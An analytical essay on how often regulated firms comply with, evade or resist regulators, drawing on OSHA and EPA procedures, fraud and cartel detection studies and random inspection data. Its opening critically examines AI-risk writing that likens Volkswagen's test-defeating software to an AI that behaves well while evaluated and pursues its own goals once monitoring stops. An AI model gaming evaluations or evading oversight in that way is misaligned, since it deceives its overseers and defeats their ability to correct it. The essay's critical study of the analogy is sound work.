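# How often regulated firms comply rather than evade

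## The question, and four things that are confused in it

Governments regulate business by writing rules on matters such as pollution, workplace safety, tax and accounting, and by giving agencies the power to check what firms do and punish those that break the rules. A regulated firm is a business that must obey such rules and that an agency can inspect. Compliance means acting as the rule requires, whatever the motive. A factory that fits a filter to avoid a fine complies as fully as one that fits it to protect the river. Legal scholars, economists and criminologists have studied for decades how far firms comply, and why. The subject has since come up in the debate about whether advanced artificial intelligence will accept human control.

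It appears there as an argument that we should expect AI systems to resist anyone who tries to correct them. Firms pursue goals, chiefly profit, and some have deceived regulators who stood in the way. Firms are one kind of goal-directed agent, meaning a system whose behaviour an observer predicts best by supposing that it selects actions to reach some end. An AI system may be another kind.

Most versions use Volkswagen as their example. The company programmed its diesel engines to run cleanly during laboratory emissions tests and to pollute more on the road. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) moves directly from this case to an AI that recognises when its developers are evaluating it, plays along, and pursues its own goals once the monitoring stops. *AI Deception* (2023) sets Volkswagen beside an experiment in simulated evolution, in which researchers used a safety test to remove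 the variants that copied themselves fastest and ended up with variants that slowed their copying only during the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) still uses the diesel scandal as its representative example of software defeating an evaluation. *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, an essay on the website of the technology publisher O'Reilly, extends the comparison to corporations in general and criticises internet companies for having "resisted attempts to restrain their behavior".

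An example like this shows that an agent under test can behave one way for the examiner and another way afterwards. To show that we should expect this behavior, we need to know how often it happens, which examples alone can't establish. If most firms that are ordered to change their conduct do so, then the reasoning that extends Volkswagen's case to AI systems would instead lead us to expect AI systems to comply. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes the danger as one in which a single failure could be irreversible. That is a fair reason for precaution even if evasion is rare, but it no longer treats firms as evidence of what agents generally do. Whether firms are a good enough model of AI systems is a separate question, which can wait until we know how often firms comply.

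The answer also depends on what counts as resistance. "Firms resist their regulators" can refer to a missed deadline, a rigged test, a clever tax scheme or open defiance of a court, and these have little in common. To tell them apart, it helps to know how a law is put into practice within a firm.

### How regulation reaches a firm

The scholar Cary Coglianese describes regulation as a chain in which an agency makes and enforces rules, firms change their behaviour, and conditions in the world improve. In *Building Better Compliance*, Coglianese calls compliance the bridge between the rules and the results. Most of what follows concerns the early part of this process, where the agency tries to find out what firms are doing and to change it.

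Once a rule is in place, such as a limit on a discharge, a guard on a machine or a deadline for a return, an agency has to monitor whether firms follow it. *Monitoring Compliance*, a page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), divides this work into on-site inspections and investigations and off-site collection and review of data. Firms supply much of that data themselves because many rules require them to report on their own conduct. The obvious weakness is that they can lie. According to EPA's *Fact Sheet* on civil enforcement, violations usually come to light through inspections, reporting requirements and tips from the public.

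Workplace safety shows most clearly what happens after an inspection. OSHA (2024), the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, describes the process in a booklet for employers. The inspector reports to an area director. If the director finds a violation, the employer receives a citation that describes it, sets a date for correcting it and proposes a penalty. The employer must post a copy near the site of the violation, where workers can see it. It then has 15 working days to accept the citation or contest it in writing, and during that time it can ask for an informal meeting to argue for a later date or settle. If it does not contest the citation in time, the citation becomes a final order that no court or agency can review. An employer that accepts must send a letter, signed by a member of management, certifying that it has corrected the violation. OSHA asks for more detailed proof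 for more serious violations and may reinspect.

According to EPA's *Basic Information on Enforcement*, the agency can send a notice, issue an order with or without a penalty, or have the Justice Department sue a firm that ignores the order. Prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for the most serious violations, those committed wilfully or knowingly. Most cases never get that far, because EPA first tries to settle. A firm that settles must meet the terms, which may include paying back what it gained by breaking the rule, but it does not have to admit that it broke one. Settlement records therefore include many firms that never admitted a violation.

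### Where the lines fall

A **violation** is any failure to meet a rule, whether by accident, neglect, inability or choice. A factory that must file an emissions return by the end of March and files it on 10 April has committed a violation, even if the delay was unintentional and harmed no one. Similarly, an employer cited by OSHA for a dangerous machine commits a violation if it repairs the machine but never posts the citation.

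Suppose a filter in the factory's chimney cracks and no one notices for three weeks. The owner can still be liable under US environmental law, because EPA describes civil liability as strict, arising from the violation itself, whatever the firm knew and even if it was an accident. Workplace safety law takes slightly more account of what the employer knew. OSHA does not class a violation as "serious" if the employer did not know of it and could not have known with reasonable diligence. Any count of violations is therefore likely to include cracked filters and late returns as well as any deliberate lawbreaking, so a high count alone is weak evidence of bad intent.

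**Evasion** is a deliberate violation combined with steps to keep the regulator from finding it. Legal categories do not match this definition well, so a count of "knowing" or "willful" violations is not a count of evasions. Under most US environmental statutes, a "knowing violation" is a felony that requires only that the firm was aware of the facts. One of EPA's examples is deciding not to install a required pollution control, which a firm can do without hiding anything. OSHA's "willful" category covers both intentional disregard of the law and plain indifference to workers' safety, so it includes employers who never bothered to check.

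A manager who switches off a working filter at night is breaking the rule deliberately, but whether he is evading it depends on why he chose the night and what he writes in the log. If he chose it because the filter is expensive to run and the night shift is small, and the log records that the filter was off from ten until six, he is breaking the rule openly. If he chose the night because inspectors come by day, or if the log shows the filter running, he is evading it. Volkswagen's engineers likewise made cars run their full emissions controls only under test conditions. The case of the cracked filter can also become evasion if an engineer finds the crack and the firm leaves it unrepaired and reports clean readings.

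**Creative compliance** means meeting the letter of a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. The term comes from the work of Doreen McBarnet, who interviewed lawyers, accountants and regulators in Britain and Australia. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, distinguishes it from paying a tax willingly, paying it grudgingly, and plain non-compliance, such as carrying undeclared cash abroad in a suitcase. In one of her cases, the British government proposed to extend value added tax (VAT), a sales tax, to heating fuel, and some institutions, including university residences, found a way to avoid it. The residence sold its boilers to a separate company but kept them in its basement. The company bought the fuel, paid the VAT and, as a commercial enterprise, reclaimed it. It then sold the residence hot water, which carried no VAT.

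McBarnet argues that nobody can say whether the boiler scheme is a violation until someone has won or lost in court, and often the authorities never bring the challenge. Even a firm that loses tends to escape the stigma of fraud, because it argued from the text of the law instead of ignoring it. So the scheme is not a violation until a court rejects it, and it is not evasion, because its owners would defend it openly. The line between schemes like this and evasion is not always clear. Australia's tax commissioner observed that some aggressive schemes had edged towards fraud, and *After Enron Will "Whiter Than White Collar Crime" Still Wash?* (McBarnet, 2006) describes how conduct that might be criminal in one legal form can be recast in another and claimed to be lawful.

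Creative compliance is awkward for anyone studying correction because it survives correction so well. British financial firms once paid part of their staff's salaries in shares, which escaped a payroll charge. The government extended the charge to payment in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Firms then paid in fine wine, which was not traded on a recognised exchange but which staff could easily turn into cash. Every employer obeyed the amended rule as written, and a firm that is very good at creative compliance will have a spotless compliance record. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) expect similar conduct under the European Union's AI Act, on the premise that firms tend to take the cheapest path. They look for it at the limits of the Act's scope, in its exemptions and in the categories that decide how heavy a firm's duties are.

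**Resistance to correction** is continuing, hiding or defending a violation after the regulator has found it and ordered it to stop. This is a behaviour, since an inspector can see whether a violation has ended. Braithwaite's *Resistant and dismissive defiance towards tax authorities* instead treats resistance as an attitude, one of five "motivational postures" that people signal to an authority. A firm with a hostile attitude may still correct every fault on time. The Volkswagen case, at least as the AI literature describes it, is not yet an example of resistance to correction, because the software defeated a test before any regulator had found the violation or ordered an end to it. The famous premise is therefore about evasion, but the conclusion drawn from it is about resisting correction.

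OSHA distinguishes a "failure to abate", which the employer has left uncorrected since an earlier inspection, from a "repeated" violation, which the employer corrected but which came back within five years. Only a failure to abate amounts to carrying on after the order; a repeated violation may be a new lapse. Inability to comply is also different from defiance. An employer that cannot meet the deadline because of events outside its control can petition for more time if it describes the steps it has taken and protects its workers in the meantime. If OSHA agrees, the deadline moves and the employer has not defied the order. Giving false information about a repair is the hidden form of resistance, and it is punishable in its own right.

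The hardest case is the firm that formally contests a citation. A good-faith contest suspends the duty to correct the disputed items until an independent review commission, or a higher court, has ruled. In the meantime the firm may lawfully run the machine as before. Although this can look like defiance to a bystander, the order does not yet bind, the firm has told OSHA exactly what it disputes, and the commission may decide that the inspector was wrong. "Defending" a violation, as defined above, means holding on to it once the order does bind, so the contest becomes resistance only if the firm loses and carries on. OSHA will not consider a contest that an employer files solely to escape its duties, but outsiders can rarely judge that motive, so it is sensible to count contests separately from both obedience and defiance in any statistics.

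### Base rates

A base rate is how common something is in a whole population. In an example with invented numbers, an industry has 10,000 firms, and 3,000 of them break some rule in one year, mostly through late returns and cracked filters. Only 200 of those 3,000 break a rule on purpose and hide it. Inspectors find violations at 1,000 firms and order them to fix the problems, but 50 do not. Newspapers report on 10 of the 200 firms that hid violations.

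A reader who knows the industry from the newspapers has seen ten firms, all of which had practised deception. The base rate of violation is 30 per cent, and that of evasion is 2 per cent (200 in 10,000). The rate of resistance to correction is 5 per cent (50 in 1,000), but it covers only the firms that received an order, and nobody knows how the other 9,000 would have responded to one. An advocate could quote any of these figures as "how often firms break the rules" without being caught in a lie.

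If 2,000 firms hid a deliberate violation instead of 200, the base rate of evasion would be 20 per cent, but the same ten stories could appear in the same newspapers. The stories made the news because they were deceptions, so they can't show how common evasion is.

People who work with regulators quote figures for whole populations. The best known is attributed to Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls in the 1940s. It holds that 20 per cent of the regulated will comply with anything, 5 per cent will try to evade, and the other 75 per cent will comply as long as they expect the authorities to catch and punish the 5 per cent. Coglianese checked the memoir and found that Bowles had done no systematic research and that the passage was about private motorists under a wartime ban on pleasure driving. Bowles himself estimated that 2 or 3 per cent of people were inherently dishonest. Later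 writers paraphrased him and applied the result to business.

Enforcement counts do not show how often firms comply. Coglianese points out that a year without any enforcement actions is equally consistent with every firm obeying the law and with none obeying it. The number of federal cases also varies from one US administration to the next, and firms' conduct is unlikely to change to match. The US Justice Department runs an annual survey of crimes against individuals, but no comparable series exists for companies, and violators have good reason to hide what they do. Estimating a base rate for firms therefore requires a method that also covers firms nobody had complained about, such as inspecting facilities at random.

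## Why the known cases of evasion are a selected sample

A firm becomes a well-known case of corporate deception only if it deliberately breaks a rule and hides the fact, somebody finds out, and the story is large or odd enough that people outside the industry keep repeating it. The American energy company Enron became one after its deception of investors about its finances came out in 2001, and Volkswagen became one after outsiders found out about its emissions software. Firms that kept the rules, or that stopped when an inspector told them to, are not among the known cases.

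The casebook includes only firms that became famous for evading, so every firm in it is an evader, whether one regulated firm in a thousand evades or nine in ten do. The argument from Volkswagen to other goal-directed agents depends on the base rate, which is the probability that a regulated firm evades. Collecting more scandals would not help estimate this rate, because every firm added would also be an evader.

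Finding more cases can raise the minimum estimate of how many firms evade. If investigators have documented evasion at 300 firms in an industry of 10,000, at least 3 per cent of its firms have evaded. But how far the true figure exceeds that minimum depends on how many evaders nobody has found, and a collection of known cases omits them.

Selection distorts estimates of evasion in two directions. In the invented industry of the previous section, the ten newspaper stories leave out both the 9,800 firms that hid nothing and 190 firms that hid a violation. From outside, a firm that has never deceived its regulator looks the same as one that has deceived it without being caught. Someone who learns about business from famous scandals will probably overestimate how many firms evade, while someone who goes by the small number of firms that agencies punish each year will probably underestimate it.

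### Dividing by the detection rate

To correct for the hidden cases we need the detection rate, the share of actual violations that the regulator or the public finds out about. Suppose a share P of all firms evades, and outsiders discover a share d of those evaders. The known rate K is then P × d, and rearranging gives

true rate = known rate ÷ detection rate, or P = K ÷ d.

Close to 3 per cent of large American companies are caught in securities fraud each year. At a known rate of 3 per cent, the true rate is 6 per cent if outsiders discover half of all evaders, 9 per cent if they discover a third, and 30 per cent if they discover a tenth. Among 1,000 firms, 30 would be caught in each case, but the number of evaders still hidden would be 30, 60 or 270.

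The estimated evasion rate is much more sensitive to the detection rate when detection is poor. With a known rate of 3 per cent, lowering the detection rate from 50 to 40 per cent raises the estimate from 6 to 7.5 per cent, whereas lowering it from 10 to 5 per cent raises the estimate from 30 to 60 per cent. The formula also works only if the known cases are real. If a fifth of the allegations are false, the known rate is 2.4 per cent, and a detection rate of one third gives an estimate of 7.2 per cent instead of 9.

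A rise in the number of known cases is hard to interpret for the same reason, since somebody may be looking harder. Because official figures on corporate crime are lacking, Lund and Sarin's *Corporate Crime and Punishment* uses three substitutes: reports of suspicious activity filed with the Treasury's financial crime unit, consumer complaints about financial firms, and whistleblower complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. All three rose over the decade the article covers. That is some evidence of more misconduct, but complaints would also have risen if consumers and whistleblowers had become more willing to complain.

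### What happened to Arthur Andersen's clients

The detection rate is hard to estimate because nobody has counted the total number of violations. One way around this is to find firms that suddenly came under closer examination for reasons unrelated to their own conduct, and compare how much wrongdoing was discovered there with how much was discovered at other firms. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the former clients of Arthur Andersen as such a group.

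Andersen was one of the five big firms that audited American companies. About a fifth of large US public companies used it, including Enron, and it collapsed after the Enron scandal. Its clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to check their books closely. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched these companies for similar fraud. The clients came under this scrutiny only because they had used Andersen.

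Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 companies that had used other auditors, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only misconduct that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Because the misconduct predated the scandal, the new scrutiny could reveal it but could not have deterred it.

If fraud was equally common in both groups beforehand, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it in the Andersen group, then the share of companies caught in that group is the true fraud rate, P. The share caught in the other group is P × d, where d is the ordinary detection rate. Dividing the second share by the first gives d, so the calculation needs only the two observable shares.

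Dyck and colleagues did this for four kinds of misconduct. They then combined two of them, fraud that auditors detected and restatements of accounts, because a new auditor is most likely to expose these. The combined detection rate was 0.33 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means that about one fraud in three comes to light in normal times. The table applies the detection-rate formula to each kind of misconduct, using the average share of companies caught between 1998 and 2005, first with the detection rate for that kind alone and then with the combined rate.

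| Kind of misconduct | Caught, average year | Its own detection rate | True rate, own detection rate | True rate, combined detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor detected | 0.8% | 0.29 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Accounting misconduct in SEC enforcement releases | 2.6% | 0.52 | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| All securities fraud in shareholder class actions | 3.4% | 0.47 | 7.2% | 10.2% |
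| Restated accounts, clerical errors excluded | 13.5% | 0.34 | 40.0% | 40.6% |

The headline estimate, in the third row, is that 10 per cent of large US public companies are committing securities fraud in an average year, with an interval from 7 to 14 per cent. Securities fraud means misleading investors with a false statement or by leaving out something important. A company counts if shareholders sued it and the case could settle for at least $3 million, a threshold meant to exclude frivolous suits. Nearly all such cases settle before a verdict, so neither the allegation nor intent is proved.

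Some of these frauds have little to do with accounts. Dyck and colleagues cite the auction house Sotheby's, whose shareholders sued because it had not told them that much of its revenue came from fixing prices with its rival Christie's. More than a third of the securities frauds in an earlier dataset by the same researchers were omissions of this kind, in which the company did not disclose another breach of the law. If the allegations are true, securities fraud is the closest thing in these data to evasion, because a company that misleads investors in its published accounts also misleads the SEC.

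The last row covers a much wider category, restatements, which are companies' corrections of accounts they have already published. By this measure, about 41 per cent of large companies misstate their accounts in an average year (30 to 55 per cent). Dyck and colleagues warn against concluding that 41 per cent commit severe misreporting, since they had no filter to remove misstatements of little consequence, although they describe the misreporting as material in their conclusion. The figure is a rate of violation, not the share of companies that deceive their regulators.

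### Why the estimate is a minimum, and what could make it too high

The estimate assumes that the scrutiny of 2001 to 2003 exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, which is almost certainly false. Some clients, a quarter by one estimate, followed their old audit partner to a new firm, and the partner may have been reluctant to expose his own earlier work. Scrutiny also increased everywhere after Enron, so fraud at the comparison companies was easier to detect than in ordinary years. Both problems make the calculated detection rate too high and therefore the estimate of fraud too low, which is why Dyck and colleagues call their figures a lower bound.

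These figures are a lower bound only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies to begin with. Many readers will doubt that, because a federal court convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, though the conviction was overturned on appeal. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures of misconduct for 1998 to 2000, and none showed a statistically significant excess among Andersen's clients. The largest excess was in restatements, at 16.4 per cent of Andersen's clients against 13.7 per cent of the others. If that gap were real, it would raise the detection rate for restatements only from 0.34 to about 0.40.

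They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, and found no significant difference between the groups. If Andersen's clients had been worse companies, or in more crooked industries, some difference should have persisted. The result also suggests that the scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If it had only sped up their discovery, there would have been fewer left to find among Andersen's clients in the later period.

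I would put less weight on the exact figure of one third. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* bases its auditor-detected measure on 21 cases, and leaving out communications and transport companies raises that detection rate from 0.29 to 0.59. The detection rate for restatements, based on 168 cases, stays between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry or region is left out. The steadier part of the combined rate therefore comes from restatements, the milder misconduct, but the 10 per cent estimate applies the combined rate to securities fraud. Using securities fraud's own detection rate lowers the estimate to 7 per cent.

 

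Dyck and colleagues prefer the higher figure because even a thorough new auditor would struggle to find something like the Sotheby's price fixing, which makes securities fraud look easier to detect than it is. The argument is reasonable, but the 10 per cent still rests on a borrowed rate. The published interval reflects only chance variation in the combined detection rate, so it does not account for this choice.

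Other methods mostly give similar or higher figures. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey of 169 finance chiefs by Dichev and co-authors, which estimated that 18 per cent of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance. A statistical model by Beneish and co-authors, based on suspicious patterns in accounts, also gave 18 per cent. In a model by Zakolyukina, which gives a much higher estimate, 73 per cent of chief executives manipulate their accounts and only 6 per cent of the manipulation is detected. That model covers breaches of accounting rules in general, so its estimate is more fairly compared with the restatement figure of 41 per cent.

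All these rates also depend on the period. The 10 per cent is the share of companies engaged in fraud in an average year, and the frauds in the data lasted about two years each, so the share that commits fraud at some point in a decade must be higher. The estimate also varies with the economy, from 15 per cent in 2000–2001 to 7 per cent in 2004–2005. The data end there, and the study could not establish whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened financial reporting, lowered the rate.

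### How many cartels get caught

A cartel is a group of rival firms that agree to fix prices or divide a market. Where that is illegal, the members have to keep the agreement secret, so a cartel fits the definition of evasion better than a misstated account does.

The best-known early estimate comes from Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*. They put the probability that US federal authorities will indict a price-fixing conspiracy in any one year at 13 to 17 per cent at most. They based this on how long the known conspiracies had lasted, because the faster authorities catch cartels, the shorter-lived the cartels in the record will tend to be.

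This is a yearly rate, which people easily mistake for the share of cartels that ever get caught. A cartel with a 15 per cent chance of discovery each year has a 56 per cent chance of being discovered within five years (1 − 0.85⁵). The yearly rate is useful for estimating how many cartels are operating. If an authority uncovers six in a year and the rate is 15 per cent, about 40 were operating.

Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, borrowed a method from ecology. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, a biologist catches 100, marks them, puts them back and later catches another 100. If 10 of the second catch are marked, the first catch was about a tenth of the population, and the lake holds roughly 1,000 fish. Ormosi treated the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, as the biologist and the firms it caught colluding as the fish.

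His data covered 492 firms in 110 cartel cases up to 2005, and 94 of the firms had been caught more than once. These repeat offenders show when the Commission missed a firm. If the Commission catches a firm in one year, finds nothing on it the next and catches it again the year after, the firm was still catchable in the middle year and the Commission missed it. Counting such gaps across all the firms gives a detection rate for each year. The rate was below 20 per cent in all but three years and often below 10.

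Even this estimate is probably too high for cartels as a whole, because the method uses data only on firms that the Commission has caught at least once, and those that have never been caught are presumably harder to catch. Bryant and Eckard's estimate has the same limitation. Ormosi also found that, in the year after they were caught, about 70 per cent of firms dropped out of the group that could be caught. These firms may have closed, given up collusion or learned to hide it better, and the model cannot distinguish between these explanations.

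Competition authorities want these numbers to help them set fines. *Probability of cartel detection* (2026), which concerns Peru, sets out the standard economic theory, in which a fine deters only if it is at least the illegal profit divided by the probability of detection. This is the detection-rate formula with profit in place of the known rate.

The record of caught cartels also leaves out firms that considered a cartel and decided against it because of the law. This gap matters just as much for estimating how often firms comply. Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi, in *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, estimated what cartels would do without enforcement by looking at times and places where they were legal. Their best estimate is that the law deters two thirds of the potential harm, and at least half on cautious assumptions, which is about seven times the harm that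 authorities detect. Davies and Ormosi also estimated that undetected harm is at least twice the detected harm. On these estimates, known cases account for only a small share of the potential harm. The shares may be different if we count firms instead of harm.

### What companies find when they investigate themselves

Estimates like these infer hidden misconduct from visible misconduct. For *The frequency of corporate misconduct* (2019), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School examined some of the hidden misconduct directly, using confidential records of internal investigations that three large multinational companies shared with him.

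*Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*, in the trade newsletter Corporate Crime Reporter, quotes at length the results of a study of three companies. In 2017 the companies, which averaged about 96,000 employees, confirmed an average of 128 cases of misconduct each. Of these, 18 were bribery, 16 were fraud in accounting or financial reporting, and the other 94 included environmental violations and abuses of workers' rights. None of the three companies appeared that year in the enforcement records of the Justice Department or the SEC, or in the records of securities fraud suits. Violation Tracker, a public database of penalties from all kinds of agencies, listed an average of two violations for each company, compared with the 128 the companies had found themselves.

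Three companies are a tiny sample, and these three were willing to show an academic their files. Soltes checked the figure against data from NAVEX, which runs hotlines where employees can report wrongdoing. Its clients received 1.4 reports per 100 employees, or 1,344 a year for a company of 96,000. Some 18.5 per cent of reports concerned corporate misconduct, and investigators confirmed half of all reports, which leaves about 124 cases. NAVEX's *Reporting volume at an all-time high; accounting-related reporting takes center stage* describes the 2023 confirmed share of 45 per cent as an 11-year high, which seems inconsistent with half in 2017. The discrepancy hardly matters, because a 45 per cent share would still give an estimate of 112.

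Soltes counted cases inside a company, though, and the formula needs a share of companies, so 2 in 128 should not be used in it as a detection rate. Doing so would multiply a known rate of 3 per cent by 64 and give 192 per cent of firms, which is impossible. In a workforce of 96,000, 128 cases are one for every 750 employees, and many will be the work of a single salesman or site manager whom the company itself then caught.

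Whether a company was evading its regulator depends on what managers did after they found the violation. Soltes observes that in many instances they chose not to tell the authorities. But a company that finds a bribe, stops the practice and says nothing has corrected the violation as well as hidden it. His data are strong evidence that violations are far more common than public records suggest, but weaker evidence about how many firms evade regulators as a policy.

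### What selection proves about frequency

Volkswagen is a selected case, so it provides no evidence that the rate of evasion is high. Its selection does not show that the rate is low either, though people who point out the selection sometimes argue as if it did. Estimating the rate requires other evidence.

The Andersen estimates show that deception was not very rare among large American public companies around 2000, but they also make it unlikely that most of these companies were committing securities fraud. In an average year 3.4 per cent were caught, so a majority could have been committing fraud only if the detection rate was below 7 per cent, and the data put it between 24 and 45 per cent. Zakolyukina's model does produce a detection rate that low, but it counts accounting manipulation of every degree. Much of the disagreement over whether "most firms cheat" is therefore about what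 counts as cheating.

Selection also limits what researchers can learn from the casebook about the causes of evasion. Suppose every firm in it had set its managers punishing sales targets. If 95 per cent of honest firms set the same targets, the targets would explain very little. To learn what makes firms evade, a researcher also needs to study firms that appear to comply, some of which are evaders nobody has caught. Inspecting firms at random partly solves this problem, at least for violations an inspector can see.

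Resistance to correction is easier to count than hidden evasion. Nobody knows the total number of hidden frauds or cartels, but a regulator has a list of the firms it has ordered to stop a violation. Some of these firms will report repairs they never made, and the regulator may not catch them all, but it knows which firms to visit and what it should find there.

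## How many firms break rules when compliance is measured

To find out how many firms break a rule, an agency has to inspect firms that it has no reason to suspect. But agencies have few inspectors and usually send them where they expect trouble, so the share of inspections that find a violation (the "hit rate") partly reflects how well the agency chose its targets. In *Next Generation Compliance* (2022), Cynthia Giles, a former head of EPA's enforcement office, imagines a state with 1,000 facilities that picks 100 of them to inspect and finds 25 in violation. The share of all facilities in violation could be anywhere from 2.5 per cent, if the other 900 all obey the rule, to 92.5 per cent, if none of them does.

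EPA rules require farm owners to tell workers about the pesticides they may be exposed to and to keep them out of areas during spraying. In 2019, inspectors visited 3,407 of the 346,000 operations subject to these rules and reported 1,903 violations, or more than one for every two visits. These figures don't show what share of all farms break the rules, because inspectors chose where to go and one farm may account for several violations.

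When an agency randomly picks which firms to inspect, every firm has the same chance of a visit whatever its conduct, so the share of violators in the sample should be roughly their share among all firms. A larger sample makes a large error less likely. Tax authorities use the same method when they audit randomly chosen returns. An agency can also avoid sampling by collecting data on every firm, usually by requiring all of them to report.

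### Random inspections under three rules

In the early 2000s, under continual pressure to say how common violations were, EPA worked with statisticians to measure them. It picked one rule under each of three laws, on hazardous waste, air pollution and water pollution, and one group of facilities subject to each rule. EPA and the states then inspected facilities in each group largely at random, which meant giving up some inspections at more suspicious sites. EPA reported the results to the White House budget office in *Expanding the Use of Outcome Measurement* (2006).

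| Facilities and rule | Random inspections | Share in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of organic chemicals that produce small quantities of hazardous waste: rules on storing, moving and disposing of it | 112 | 34.3% (± 8.1) |
| Makers of ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas: rules on toxic air pollution | 67 | 49.2% (± 5) |
| Cities whose sewers carry sewage and rainwater in the same pipes: rules on overflows | 214 | 61.4% (± 5) |

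Environmental officials tend to expect much lower figures. In a talk at Harvard, Giles (2020) said that when she asks colleagues how widespread violations are, the most common answer is 5 to 10 per cent. Even the lowest rate in the table is more than three times that.

The highest rate is for city governments, which people overlook when they quote the range of 35 to 60 per cent as a fact about business. The rates for firms are 34 and 49 per cent. These figures cover violations of every kind, because EPA's report did not separate the serious ones, so a plant that mislabelled a drum of waste may count the same as one that dumped it. The inspections were random within each industry, but EPA chose the three industries, so the results are weak evidence about others.

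These rates are minimums, at least for the rules the inspectors were checking, because even random visits miss some violations. Giles notes that inspectors cannot find certain serious violations on site, however skilled they are. A plant that ran its controls properly only while inspectors were present would also have passed, as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory.

EPA decided that the method was too expensive to repeat widely. The direct cost was only a little over $300,000 in 2018 prices, but each random visit also replaced one to a likely polluter. Giles adds that most industries have too many facilities for a representative sample to be affordable, but that is not quite right, because the sample an agency needs stops growing once the population is large. About 385 inspections give a margin of five points either way whether an industry has 10,000 facilities or a million. The expense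 comes from needing a new sample for each of EPA's many combinations of industry and rule. The ethylene oxide figure was cheap because the industry was tiny. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 67 inspections can produce a five-point margin only if there were about 80 plants in all, so inspectors must have visited most of them.

The EPA Office of Inspector General (2007) looked at how other federal agencies used random sampling and listed the obstacles EPA faced, including limited resources and difficulty getting states to supply data from random inspections. Ho and Honigsberg, reviewing Giles's book for the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Notice & Comment* blog, wrote that the ethylene oxide figure was then about 15 years old and that random sampling is too rare to have produced a reliable replacement.

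### What dischargers report about themselves

The Clean Water Act requires facilities that release waste into rivers and lakes to hold permits that limit their discharges. Those with individual permits must report what they discharge, usually monthly, and disclose any violations. About 7,000 of them, including refineries, chemical plants and city sewage works, count as major dischargers. Giles reports that between 72 and 75 per cent of these disclosed at least one violation in each year from 2013 to 2021. For many years, between 20 and 25 per cent have been in "significant noncompliance", EPA's term for violations that are more frequent, larger or more serious.

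A firm can leave a bad reading out of its report, so these rates are also minimums. They are poor evidence of evasion, however, because a refinery that reports exceeding its limit in March has broken the rule openly. Nearly three quarters of the country's largest water polluters admit to breaking the law every year, which is strong evidence that violations are common and, if anything, a sign that these firms are honest.

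Smaller dischargers did worse at first. About 40,000 have individual permits, and by 2015 about 36 states and territories collected electronic reports from at least three quarters of those in their area. In those places, 60 per cent of smaller dischargers were in serious noncompliance in 2008. By 2015 the rate had fallen to 32 per cent, after EPA and the *New York Times* had drawn attention to it. EPA put the rate for large and small dischargers together at 29.4 per cent in 2018. The other states sent EPA only summaries, and reported a rate of 18 per cent for 2008. EPA rejected the idea that dischargers in those states were cleaner.

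Reports on air pollution are much less reliable because they come through the states. Unlike water dischargers, most major sources of air pollution do not report their emissions directly to EPA. State inspectors look for serious violations and are supposed to pass on what they find. The states' figures imply that about 3 per cent of major air sources are in serious violation.

In the late 1990s EPA's inspector general checked some states' files. Pennsylvania had reported six significant violators among about 2,000 major sources. The auditors read 270 files and found another 64, or 24 per cent of the files they read. If they picked files that looked suspicious, the rate for the whole state was lower. But even if the unread files contained no other significant violators, 70 among 2,000 is 3.5 per cent, more than ten times the rate Pennsylvania reported. The auditors found rates of about 25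 per cent in five more states. New York had reported no significant violators among 2,300 major sources.

In these cases the state kept the violation from EPA. One state told the auditors that it left violators off the list because EPA's involvement slowed the process. A violator in that state's records had not necessarily hidden anything, so the gap between the official rate and the true one does not measure deception by firms.

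### Public agencies and private firms under the same law

Cities appear in both the inspection data and the discharge reports, so it matters whether they behave like firms. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same statute. Their Clean Air Act data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals between 2000 and 2011. Their Safe Drinking Water Act data covered 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, between 2010 and 2013. Governments owned 11 per cent of the power plants, 18 per cent of the hospitals and 89 per cent of the water utilities.

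Researchers expected public agencies to comply less than private firms. A private firm can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, whereas a public manager has to win political approval for the money. Penalties are also less of a threat to a public agency, since a regulator can hardly close a city's water supply, and a fine falls on the same public that the regulator serves. Public agencies also have a better chance of political relief. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, lost to regulators and in court over the Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption through legislation.

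As expected, public facilities broke the rules more often than private ones, but the differences were small. In an average year, just over 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance with some air rule, and just over 5 per cent were high-priority violators, a status for facilities that fail, often persistently, to meet core obligations. After controls for size, location and past record, public ownership raised the chance of each by about one percentage point, or 9 per cent of the first rate and 20 per cent of the second. Public water utilities exceeded health standards or skipped required treatment 14 per cent more often than private ones, relative to the average, and committed 29 per cent more violations of the testing and reporting rules. Regulators were also about 20 per cent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital for violating the air rules than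 a private one.

When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air sample to every kind of facility, the difference between public and private ownership was no longer statistically significant. The air data also come from the records that the inspector general had found badly incomplete, so the 5 per cent rate is probably far too low. The comparison between public and private facilities can still be valid if states overlook violators of both kinds equally often. For drinking water, Konisky and Teodoro argue that regulators are more likely to go easy on public bodies, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

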